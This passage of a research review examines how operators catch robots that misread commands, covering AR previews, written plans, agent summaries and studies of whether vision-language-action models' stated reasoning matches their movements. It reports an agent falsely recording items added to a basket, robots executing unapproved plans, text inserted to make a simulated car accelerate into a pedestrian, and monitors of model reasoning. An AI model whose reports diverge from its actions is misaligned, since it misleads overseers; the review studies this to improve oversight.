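Previews can also help people who are busy with their own part of a job. Macciò and colleagues had 12 people assemble a wooden chair with a Baxter robot that brought parts and tools. Each person did this twice, once with the hologram that moved three seconds ahead of the arm and once without a headset.

With the hologram, participants had significantly fewer accidental collisions, and at least half had none. They also helped the robot more often, for instance by straightening a tool it was about to grasp badly. The job took about as long either way. The robot followed a fixed script, which left little time to save.

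The headset condition had an extra advantage. Participants lined up the parts and tools with their holograms before starting, so they may have known the workspace better than in the other condition, where the experimenters laid everything out.

The robot's script contained no misread commands, so participants had no wrong task to notice. The extra help does show that people acted on the hologram's preview of the next movement. When a robot has misread a command, though, the useful response is to stop it, and someone in the habit of helping might instead straighten the wrong tool so that the robot can pick it up.

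The way a display shows the planned motion also matters. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, tested several headset designs for people working near a flying drone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, a design called NavPoints, which shows the planned path, gave the best performance, and people liked it most. An arrow worked reasonably well but gave little detail. A third design made the drone look like a giant floating eye that looked where it was going, and one participant said it made them very nervous. A drone's body gives few clues to its next move, so a drawn path may help more with a drone than with a robot arm already reaching towards a cup.

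### What the drawing distracts from

People who see a robot's path drawn in front of them may still fail to predict what it will do. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, gave 30 people the same information either in a headset or on a phone. A robot dog explored a cluttered room and marked tables where the participants had to solve word puzzles. Both displays showed the robot's position and the next 4.5 metres of its path.

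The team paused the task three times. Each time, they blanked the headset view and asked six questions about where the robot and any hazards were, what they were doing and what would happen next. The hazards included a remote-control car, a head-high obstacle and a person walking in while looking at a phone.

The headset helped people tell where the robot was. At the first stop, 13 of 15 people with the headset knew the robot's position relative to them, compared with 7 of 15 with the phone. The headset did not help them notice or understand the hazards, or predict the robot's next move, such as which part of the room it would enter. The groups were small, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

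Eye tracking suggests why. People with the phone spent 65% of their fixation time on its screen. People with the headset display spent only 35% on its small map, but another 28% on the paths and symbols drawn in the room. They spent about 30% on the room itself, almost the same as the phone group. Qu and colleagues conclude that designers should use such drawings more sparingly, and suggest that practice might let people follow them with less attention.

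The lack of improvement in prediction is the more worrying result for catching misreadings, because the operator has to see where the robot is going. However, the participants had not told the robot where to go, so they had no intended destination to compare with the path. The room was about 9 by 7 metres, so the 4.5 metres of drawn path may also have ended before the robot's destination.

Headsets can restrict what people see as well as where they look. The one in this study left about 108 degrees of unobstructed view measured diagonally, well below normal vision. Both groups wore it, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may have made hazards harder for everyone to notice. The headset that Macciò and colleagues used could draw holograms only within a 52-degree diagonal, which is about 98 cm from corner to corner at a distance of one metre. Someone bent over a chair leg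 could easily miss a hologram at the far end of the table.

One way to make these displays less distracting is to show less. Chandan, Albertson and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Visualization Policies of Augmented Reality for Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained a program called VARIL to choose which paths and markers to display in a simulated warehouse with 12 robots. It learned from 6,000 examples in which one of the researchers had judged what was worth showing. Twenty-five people then used VARIL and two displays that were always on, one based on ARROCH and one on the drone designs. With VARIL, robots spent less time waiting for people, and people found the display less distracting.

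VARIL learned from the researcher's choices when a worker needs to know about a robot, such as when it is waiting for help. A robot that has misread a command looks like any other robot at work, so a program like this could hide the planned path that would reveal the mistake. A safer rule might be to show the path briefly after every new command and hide it once the operator has approved it.

### Predicted videos of the outcome

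A preview can show the result of a plan as well as the robot's movement. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) builds a simulated copy of a room from the robot's own map and runs the plan in it. In the experiment, 93 people were asked to predict whether plans would succeed, using either a video of the simulated run or a video of the map data alone.

In some questions, a step was impossible, as when a one-armed robot tried to open a fridge while holding a mug. The simulation improved people's accuracy on these by up to 18%, helped by the error messages it could display. In other questions, every step ran but the final arrangement could be wrong, such as a tower with its blocks in the wrong order. These questions are the closest to a misread command, and the improvement on them was not statistically significant. This result is weak evidence against predicted videos, because only two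 of the five questions were of this type and both involved the same blocks. The simulation also doesn't draw some changes. If a robot slices a pepper, the program records this as text, but the pepper on the screen stays whole.

Other systems generate the video with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes certain actions. *Learning Primitive Embodied World Models* (2025) suggests, as a future application, that an operator could watch such a video in a headset and correct or edit it before the robot moves. *Foresee* (2026) gave 24 people generated previews of their own next steps, rather than a robot's, in tasks such as painting and mixing cocktails. Neither paper tests whether an operator would notice from a predicted video that a robot has misread a command.

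In several recent robots, an AI model checks the plan. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025), a vision-language model compares predicted images with the instruction, rejects unsuitable plans and can ask for human help if no plan is suitable. In PerceptTwin, the language model that checks results correctly flagged a pepper that ended up on top of a cooler instead of inside it. But it also twice rejected a plan for a block tower because it inferred that the tower belonged inside a box, which the command never mentioned. Because the checker can misread the command too, the operator still needs to see the result.

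The predictions can also mislead. *Verify2Act* (2026) tested a checker with different world models. With one of them, 38% of plans failed to gain approval within the allowed number of attempts, and the robot carried them out anyway. These unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved plans, so approval was a poor predictor of success. An operator who relied on the same predictions could also have been misled.

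A good prediction can also go out of date while the robot is moving. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, built a program that keeps comparing the predicted images with the camera's images and makes a new plan when they no longer match. This raised the average success rate on six real tasks by 9.17%. The video an operator approved may therefore cover only the first part of the movement, and the robot should show a new preview if the new plan involves a different object or destination.

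## Experiments in which people read a robot's plan, reasons or account of a failure

A drawn path looks the same whether or not the robot registered "once it's dry". A written plan can include that condition as a separate step, and it can cover a long job without making the operator watch an animation of it. In exchange, the operator has to work out from words or symbols what the robot will do. Suppose the command is "put the red cup on the upper shelf once it's dry". A robot could present its plan in several forms:

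| Form | The plan |
|---|---|
| Text | Wait until the red cup is dry. Pick it up. Put it on the upper shelf. |
| Behaviour tree | A diagram with one branch for each step, which the robot runs from left to right: check that the red cup is dry, grasp it, place it on the upper shelf |
| Code | `wait_until(dry(red_cup)); pick(red_cup); place(red_cup, upper_shelf)` |
| Temporal logic | `(¬lifted U dry) ∧ F on_upper_shelf` |

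In temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, U means "until", F means "at some point" and G means "always". The formula means that the robot must not lift the cup until it is dry, and must have it on the upper shelf at some point.

If the robot dropped the condition, each version would be a little shorter but otherwise look normal. An operator can recognise a wrong cup in a plan, but can catch a dropped condition only by noticing that something is missing.

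### Working out what a set of rules allows

A temporal logic formula allows every plan that satisfies it. The formula above allows the robot to put the cup on the shelf upside down, or to put it there and then take it away again. To check a formula, an operator has to look for bad plans that it would allow.

In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested how well 62 people could judge whether a set of rules guarantees a win for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The team had to avoid its opponents, reach a flag and bring it home. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that adds time limits. Each participant judged 30 sets of rules, deciding whether every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them.

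Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%. The scoring was slightly strict, because participants who saw that the rules were faulty but chose the wrong fault got no credit.

Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they misjudged rules that allowed a losing plan more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An operator could do the same when checking a robot's plan. If the rules lack "once it's dry", the operator could easily imagine the robot putting a dry cup on the shelf and approve the rules, even though they also allow a wet one.

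Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Participants with more experience in formal methods scored somewhat higher (the correlation was 0.28), but the 13 who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

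The game is a harder test than most household commands, because an operator who reads "pick up the blue cup" can see the mistake without reasoning about every possible plan. The result applies more directly to long lists of rules and to conditions the robot has left out.

It also casts doubt on the common claim in robotics that people can interpret rules written in temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors. They suggest showing example runs next to the rules, or asking people to choose between several sets of rules instead of approving or rejecting a single set.

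### Letting a program do the checking

Another option is to have a person confirm each rule and a program check whether the plan obeys them all. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) did this in *VeriPlan*, a system for everyday planning that doesn't involve a robot. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a plan. The model also extracts rules from the description and translates them into temporal logic, then back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and can ask for new versions of the others. Sliders set how strictly each rule applies.

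A model checker then examines every state the plan passes through and lists any rules the plan breaks. The language model has up to three attempts to produce a plan that breaks none. Each ticked rule works like a small read-back of one condition.

Twelve people used the system to schedule a week, cook a dinner or escort members of a quarrelling family to a counselling room. Each person did two of these tasks, with the full system and with three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly higher than the plain language model on plan quality, usefulness and satisfaction. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

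The interviews are more informative about misreadings. One participant compared confirming the rules to "fact-checking" that the system was listening. In the version that didn't let people correct the rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the system had translated their request wrongly, so they had evidently noticed the errors. But Lee and colleagues did not count how many wrong rules people ticked, so the study doesn't measure how often people caught errors.

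The design also has a gap between what the user reads and what the program enforces. The user confirms an English sentence, while the model checker uses a formula. Among the published templates is a rule that a robot should keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The formula beside it is

`G (robotCleaning U (cleaningComplete ∨ ¬robotBatteryDead))`

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the robot has to clean until the job is complete or the battery is *not* dead. A charged battery satisfies this immediately, so the robot need not clean at all. The extra symbol may be only a typing error in the table, but it shows how an operator could approve a correct sentence while the robot follows a different rule. Translating the formula back into English would reveal the error only if the language model translated the formula as written, rather than as the user probably meant it.

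If an operator ticks a rule that names the wrong cup, the model checker will approve a plan for that cup, even if the translation is perfect.

### Correcting a behaviour tree

In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025), people corrected the plan of a real robot arm. The plan comes from one video of a person doing the task. Software tracks the hand and the objects, turns the movement into a behaviour tree, and then replaces the coordinates with short descriptions, such as "plate center, touching, turning 90°". The user reads the tree on a screen and asks for changes aloud. A language model edits the tree, and the user can ask for more changes, restore the previous version or send the plan to the robot.

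The descriptions can make a robot's mistake obvious. In one researcher's trial, the tracking software placed the spout of a jug below the rim of the glass it was pouring into, and the jug hit the glass when the robot followed this plan. The error would mean little to most people as a coordinate, but anyone can see that "below" is wrong for pouring. The researcher asked the robot to pour without touching the glass, and the language model changed "below" to "above".

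In the main experiment, 10 people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, started with a plan for wiping the top part of a tray and had to extend it to the whole tray. They made 24 requests in total. After each one, they rated whether the new plan matched what they had asked for:

| Rating | Requests |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | 17 |
| Partly satisfied | 4 |
| Not satisfied | 3 |

The language model got at least part of the request wrong in 7 of 24 cases, by the users' account. It sometimes made only some of the requested changes and sometimes added changes nobody had asked for. All 10 users reached a plan that cleaned the tray.

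An experimenter also compared every request with the resulting plan, and mostly agreed with the users. This is some of the better evidence that people can read a robot's plan and notice when it has misread a request. However, the plan was short, everyone worked on the same tray, and the software prompted people to check by asking for a rating after every change. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a tree works better than a list of steps or a drawing.

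A written plan can expose only errors that its vocabulary can express. In this system, "above" means any height over a centimetre, so an operator can't tell from that word whether the jug will pass 2 cm or 15 cm over the glass. Angles are also limited to multiples of 45 degrees when the software first describes a movement. The trees can't represent a check such as "is the cup dry?", so the robot would have to drop that condition even if the language model had understood it.

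Some errors are visible in the tree but hard to interpret. Merlo and colleagues gave the language model 20 requests to pour more or less water, and it handled 17 of them well. One request was to leave "a little less space in the glass", and the model reduced the angle of the jug, which would pour less water instead of more. To catch this, an operator would have to work out how a change in angle affects the water level. This takes more reasoning than recognising a wrong cup, and people will often skip it if the verification argument is right.

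### Long records of a software agent's work

A plan for wiping a tray fits on one screen, but longer jobs produce longer plans and records. Much of the recent evidence on how people read these comes from software agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The team ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

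In the first study, people used the agent for several tasks at once and could change its plan or take over the browser. Of the attempts that finished, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting tuna recipes and 10 of 12 when comparing aquarium tickets.

Many of the errors were small assumptions that greatly affected the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One found out because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

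The agent's record could also be wrong. One person read that the agent had added three items to the shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two. A robot's written record can be wrong in the same way if the software that writes it doesn't check what the arm did.

#### Three ways to shorten the record

For the second study, the team made three summaries by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second was a short text that explained the answer and linked to screenshots as citations. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged finished answers, two wrong and one correct for each type of summary.

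| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers not accepted | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 8% | 391 |
| Text with citations | 52% | 17% | 390 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 0% | 525 |

If the first two columns are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ is about 1.1 for the flowchart and 1.0 for the text. The requirements list looks better, but its false-alarm rate of zero comes from only 12 judgements of correct answers, which is too few for a useful d′. People could also answer that they didn't have enough information, which sometimes counted as right. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking could reflect the tasks as much as the summaries.

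People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this judgement easy because it shows sensible steps but not how well the agent carried them out. A robot's plan to "find the cup, grasp it, place it on the shelf" looks just as reasonable when the robot has chosen the wrong cup.

#### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study tested a new display built around the requirements and assumptions. Clicking on one took the user to the relevant screenshot and part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

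| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Seconds needed to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report overall accuracy of 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new one. The counts in the table follow from these figures and the average confidence ratings. By these counts, people caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, and accuracy rose slightly only because they accepted two more correct answers with the new one.

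With so few participants, the 41 seconds saved could be due to chance. The rise in confidence on wrongly accepted answers is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval for the effect of 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations. If the rise is real, it is a serious drawback, because an operator who feels surer after approving the wrong cup has less reason to keep watching the arm.

The ticks may have contributed. They followed the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. A tick next to "the cup is blue" could likewise make a robot's misreading look more convincing. Checking the requirement itself would be more useful to an operator, and a display could show it without a tick.

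These results probably understate how well an operator would catch a simple misreading. The participants had not chosen their tasks and had to judge facts they didn't know, such as ticket prices, unlike an operator checking a robot's plan for handling a cup. The list of assumptions may apply better to robot operators. A line such as "I assume the cup can lie on its side" lets the operator object to something an ordinary plan would leave out, but the robot can only list an assumption if it recognises that it has made one.

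### Explanations that start from a failure

Other experiments give people an explanation after the robot has encountered a problem, or just before. These studies are poor evidence of whether people notice misread commands, because the robot has already detected the problem or the experimenter already knows about it.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) make this explicit in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*. Their simulated robot records a status for each action, such as detecting, grasping or placing an object:

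| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | In progress |
| 1 | Completed |
| −1 | Error |

Any action with the status −1 counts as a failure and triggers the explanation. A robot that carries the blue cup instead of the red one to the shelf completes every action, so every status is 1 and no explanation is triggered. Das and colleagues also assume that the plan itself is sound.

Such experiments can show which information helps people find the cause of a problem they already know about. For example, an operator who has just stopped a robot on its way to the wrong cup needs to know whether to repeat the command, reword it or move something on the table.

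#### Which information helps a novice

Das and colleagues showed 70 novices simulated failures of a robot moving an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The failures had six causes, such as an object hidden behind another or a fault in the robot's navigation. Participants first diagnosed six failures without help, then 12 more in one of five groups. The team measured how much they improved at naming the cause and a solution.

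| Group | Explanation when the robot can't see the object |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Failed action | It could not find the object |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because the object is hidden from view |
| Failed action and previous action | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object because the object is hidden from view |

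Explanations that included the cause improved people's diagnoses significantly more than those that gave only actions, and more than no explanation. Explanations that included the previous action also helped more than no explanation. The full explanation worked best overall and helped most clearly with faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the pictures.

In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network wrote the full explanations for an office it had not seen in training. Across versions of the network, the explanations matched the intended wording about 82% of the time on average, and the team used the best version. People named the causes significantly better with the network's explanations than with none. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people given explanations written by hand, but with 12 to 15 people per group, the experiment could easily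 have missed a moderate difference.

A misreading can lead to a failure that triggers an explanation. If the robot hears "cap" and there is no cap on the table, its search will fail. The explanation would expose the misreading if it named the object, as in "I could not find the red cap". The explanations in this study referred only to "the object", which would hide the misreading but was enough here because participants already knew which object the robot was supposed to fetch.

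#### Explaining early or late

A robot that monitors its own assumptions can explain a problem before it fails. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this with a robot that picked up a screw and put it in a caddy, a tray for parts. Before and during each action, the robot checked conditions such as whether the caddy was within reach. If a condition didn't hold, it stopped and named the problem. A second version gave an explanation only after an action had failed, such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". A third said only that it could not complete its task.

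The experimenter caused three kinds of failure, and 186 people each watched three videos online, one for each version of the robot. These are the shares who chose the correct cause from a list:

| Cause | No reason given | Explanation after the failure | Explanation before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
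| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The early explanation did significantly better than the others for all three causes. People also trusted the robot that explained early more (4.47 out of 7, against 4.08 for the late explanation and 3.66 without a reason), and 127 of the 186 participants preferred it.

The content of the explanations probably mattered more than their timing. The early explanation gave the underlying cause, while the late one gave only the action that had failed, and Das and colleagues had already found that adding the cause helps. A fair test of timing would give people the same explanation at two different moments.

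An incomplete explanation could also mislead people, even when it was true. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard the late explanation wrongly concluded that the bin contained screws the robot couldn't detect, compared with 5% of those who were given no reason. Someone asking why a robot went to the wrong cup could be misled in the same way by "I detected a cup at the front of the table", which is true of either cup.

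The robot's checks concern the world and its own abilities, so it can misread a command and still pass all of them. A designer could add a check on the command itself, such as whether only one object on the table matches it. This would expose some ambiguous commands, but a robot that wrongly heard "cap" would still pass if there were exactly one cap on the table.

#### More detail does not always help

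Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a real robot instead of videos. Fifty-five people who had never worked physically with a robot filled a shelf with a Baxter robot over four rounds. The robot couldn't pick up some objects, others were too heavy for it to carry, and some had to go where it couldn't reach. When it failed, it asked the person for help.

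The robot explained its failure at one of three levels of detail. The lowest level gave only the failed action, as in "I can't carry the object". The middle level added the cause. The highest level also gave the last action that had worked, and made the request for help more specific.

The paper reports that in the first round, everyone given the lowest or highest level of detail solved the picking failures, which were easy to understand from watching the gripper. When an object was too heavy, 82% succeeded with the lowest level, 55% with the middle and 97% with the highest. When the robot couldn't reach the right place, 18% succeeded with the lowest level and 61% with the highest.

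The poor result for the middle level comes from 11 people, six of whom succeeded. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can hinder people if it doesn't point to a solution. The result may also be due to chance, since the group was small.

The failures to place an object are especially relevant here because the person could misread the robot's request. "Place it for me" doesn't include a location, and the team thinks some people put the object on the upper shelf when it belonged on the lower one. The most detailed request gave the location as "the shelf location that is out of my reach". Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a clearer instruction rather than from a better explanation of the failure. The equivalent for a robot reporting its own plan is to name the shelf where it will put the object.

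People's satisfaction with the explanations in the first round did not differ significantly between the three levels, although their success did. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a weak substitute for measuring whether people respond correctly.

Two further groups started with the highest level and received less detail in later rounds. In the third round of the hardest failure, 2 and 4 of the 11 people in these groups put the object in the right place, compared with 8 of 11 who kept the full explanation. In the fourth round, the numbers were 5 and 7, compared with 8. These figures don't support the team's conclusion well that the two groups performed about as well as the full-explanation group by the end. A robot that shortens its read-backs as people gain experience could leave out the detail that exposes an error, so it should probably keep naming the object and the place.

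#### Diagnosis or advice

An operator who knows something is wrong may want to know what to do more than why it happened. In *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova compared these two kinds of help in an online study of 200 people. Each person guided a robot that had run into trouble while fetching a cup, and had up to 20 actions to get the cup to the couch. They chose each action from a list of 17, such as moving to another place or picking up an object, and the interface showed the result in one of 285 recorded videos.

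Depending on the group, the interface suggested diagnoses, recommended actions, did both or did neither. When it gave suggestions, they were right 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, which made 10 groups of 20 people each.

Recommended actions clearly increased the share of people who solved the problem, with or without a diagnosis. Diagnoses alone helped people name the fault but did not clearly help them fix it. The success rate ranged from 60% in the group that received only diagnoses, which were correct 90% of the time, to 100% in the group that received only recommendations that were always correct.

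People did worst when the suggestions were right 90% of the time, and better at both 80% and 100%. Banerjee and colleagues think people trusted the 90% accurate suggestions too much. They also suspect that adding a diagnosis protects people from bad recommendations, and advise designers to show both. The evidence for this protective effect is weak because it comes from the pattern across small groups, and the statistical model did not test whether the effect of accuracy depends on the kind of help people receive. The possibility still matters for operators because their robots should be right far more than 90% of the time.

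One of the four faults in this experiment resembles a misreading. The task description placed the cup on the kitchen counter, but it was on the dining table. The robot went to the counter as instructed. Participants saw that the counter was empty and had to work out that the robot was looking in the wrong place. If a different cup had been on the counter, the robot could have picked it up and carried it to the couch without an error, and the interface would have had no fault to diagnose.

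## Tests of whether a robot's stated reasons and confidence match what it does

Researchers can test a robot's written plans and stated confidence without an operator by comparing them with what the robot does. These tests can show whether a display would have given operators any sign of a misreading, but not whether they would have noticed it.

### How a robot writes before it moves

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a VLA to write text before the robot moves. The VLA restates the task, lists the steps of a plan, picks the current step, and describes the next movement and the positions of the gripper and objects in the image. It then uses this text as an extra input to output the movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also writes out its reasoning in ordinary language as it works.

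*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler format with three parts: the whole plan, the steps already done and the next step. The network itself determines when to stop the robot and write an update. An interface can show this text to the operator as the network writes it.

Suppose the command is "put the red cup on the shelf". The text and the movement can each be right or wrong:

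| | The arm takes the red cup | The arm takes the blue cup |
|---|---|---|
| The text names the red cup | There is nothing to catch | The text hides the misreading |
| The text names the blue cup | The operator may stop a robot that was about to do the right thing | The text exposes the misreading |

A robot is more dangerous when its text is correct but its movement is wrong than when both are wrong, because an operator who has just read "red cup" has a reason to stop watching. An example is the robot that delivered a knife when its supervising model's plan specified the peeler. If the text is also wrong, the operator can see the error and stop the robot before it moves.

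### How often the movement departs from the text

In Wu and colleagues' tests on familiar simulated tasks, the robot's text was always right, and most failures came from its movement. In one example, the text named a can of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. An operator reading the text would have seen no sign of these failures, though many were probably clumsy grasps rather than grasps of the wrong object. The paper does not report how often the robot's movements departed from its text overall.

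*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a robot's gripper movements matched its stated intentions. The study tested DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes a few sentences before each ten-step stretch of movement. About 81% of these texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. In those cases, the gripper's fingers then moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and more than 2 mm in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved 2 mm or less.

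The 76% is less alarming than it looks, because a robot can write "grasp the pot" while its arm is still moving toward it. The contradictions are harder to excuse, because when the robot wrote that it was releasing something, its fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

In a similar test for self-driving cars, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) selected cases in which a model's text stated that the car would go left or right, then checked which side its planned path ended on (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*).

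| Model | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (driving) | Left or right | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 (driving) | Left or right | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (driving) | Left or right | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| DeepThinkVLA (robot arm) | Grasp or release, when the fingers moved | About 38% |

Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the text from the two Nvidia Alpamayo models barely predicted where the path would end. The measure may be too harsh, though, because a car that nudges left around a truck and then returns to its lane could end up slightly to either side of where it started.

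Even a high agreement rate can mislead an operator. If a robot takes the right cup in 90 of 100 runs and its text names the right cup in all 100, text and movement agree 90% of the time, but the text reveals none of the ten errors. None of these studies reports the most useful figure, which would be the share of misreadings in which the text also names the wrong thing.

### Whether the text steers the movement

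Text and movement can agree simply because the network derives both from the same camera image. Researchers test whether the text has any influence on the movement by changing the text and keeping everything else the same.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested in a driving simulator whether a model's text affects the path it plans. The text from one model, ORION, usually agreed with the car's changes of speed. The team took text that had preceded braking in one drive and inserted it at every step of another. The planned path became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. This effect did not depend on the text's meaning, since shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps and 0.43 metres) and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

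Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed with its driving less often than ORION's did, but the meaning of the text had more effect on its driving. Inserting a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the planned path by 0.35 metres over two seconds, and telling the car to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The simulator looked unlike the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on text than it normally would.

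Manalu and colleagues found that AutoVLA, the model with 93% agreement, also responded more to whether there was any text than to what most of it meant. Deleting the text moved AutoVLA's path further than reversing the stated decision did.

For an operator who only has to approve or reject a plan, it might be enough that the read-back matches the robot's movement. A read-back that always matches gives good warning of a misread command, even if it has no influence on the movement. But without that influence, the match may not last. If the part of the network that writes text processes a command correctly and the part that moves the arm does not, the read-back may not match the movement.

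The text's influence on the robot's actions matters more when the operator wants to correct the robot by editing that text. Results for DeepThinkVLA seem to conflict on whether this works. Karnik and colleagues replaced the model's text in 100 simulated runs. The arm succeeded in 86% of runs with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences could be due to chance, so correcting the text had no clear benefit.

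In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit with the same model. When its instructions named the wrong object, the model completed the intended task in 11.5% of runs. Success rose to 59.3% when they kept the wrong instructions but supplied the text the model would have written for the correct ones. When both the instructions and the text were correct, success was 97.3%.

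The difference probably comes from what other information the arm had about its goal. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the arm could get the goal from there. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks set in the same scene, so when the instruction was wrong, only the supplied text identified the right goal. If a robot has misheard "cup" as "cap", an operator might therefore help somewhat by editing the plan. Correcting the command as well should work better, because the robot then has no conflicting text.

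Zawalski and colleagues tested a related kind of correction, in which they rewrote the robot's text using human feedback. According to Trinh and colleagues, this raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. The instructions in those tests were correct, and the feedback fixed the robot's own mistakes.

Text can guide a robot into mistakes as well as correct actions. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four simulated trials, although it had always stopped without the text. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

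### Making text and movement agree

Wu and colleagues tried to make a robot's movements match its written steps while it was running. Their system generates ten possible movements for each step, simulates them, and uses a vision-language model to check whether each result matches the text. The robot carries out the first movement that passes. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of tasks.

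The method can also show an operator an error before it happens, because if the text names the wrong cup, the check favours a movement that takes that same cup. But the experiments took place in simulation, where the system could predict each result using exact copies of the scene. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings, and that model could be wrong.

Training can also make a model's text match its movement more closely. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the network chose its action. They divided a driving model's output into a scene description, a justification, a decision and a path. A second network scored whether these were consistent with one another, and the researchers rewarded the driving model for consistency as well as for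 a good path.

| Training | Fully consistent outputs | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Rewarded for the path only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Rewarded for the path and consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Consistency rose a lot, while driving accuracy fell slightly. However, the scoring network was trained on judgments from Google's Gemini, which also judged the final outputs, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. Gemini's judgments did match the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on which parts it was comparing.

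Foutter and colleagues also point out that consistency does not prove faithfulness, because a network can choose its path in some other way and write a justification that happens to fit. They tested this by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Both the text and the path responded appropriately in only 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. A difference of about two scenes is weak evidence about which model is better, but both did poorly.

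Karnik and colleagues trained a monitor that reads a VLA's text as it appears and predicts whether the finished text will be right about the scene and propose a suitable action. Its predictions agreed with an AI judge 88.9% of the time for Alpamayo 1.5 and 85.4% of the time for DeepThinkVLA. On the driving texts, it flagged 86.4% of the wrong ones and 10.3% of the right ones (a d′ of about 2.4). When a different AI model judged a smaller sample, the monitor flagged only 71.2% of the wrong texts.

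The monitor can also steer the VLA towards better wording. Steering raised the share of correct driving texts from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate on the 300 hardest clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Steering adds about 81% to the driving model's inference time.

Steering made the robot arm's text more accurate but barely changed its behaviour. Correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. This could make things worse for an operator, because correcting the text removes a warning if the arm still makes the same mistakes.

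### Confidence with a guarantee

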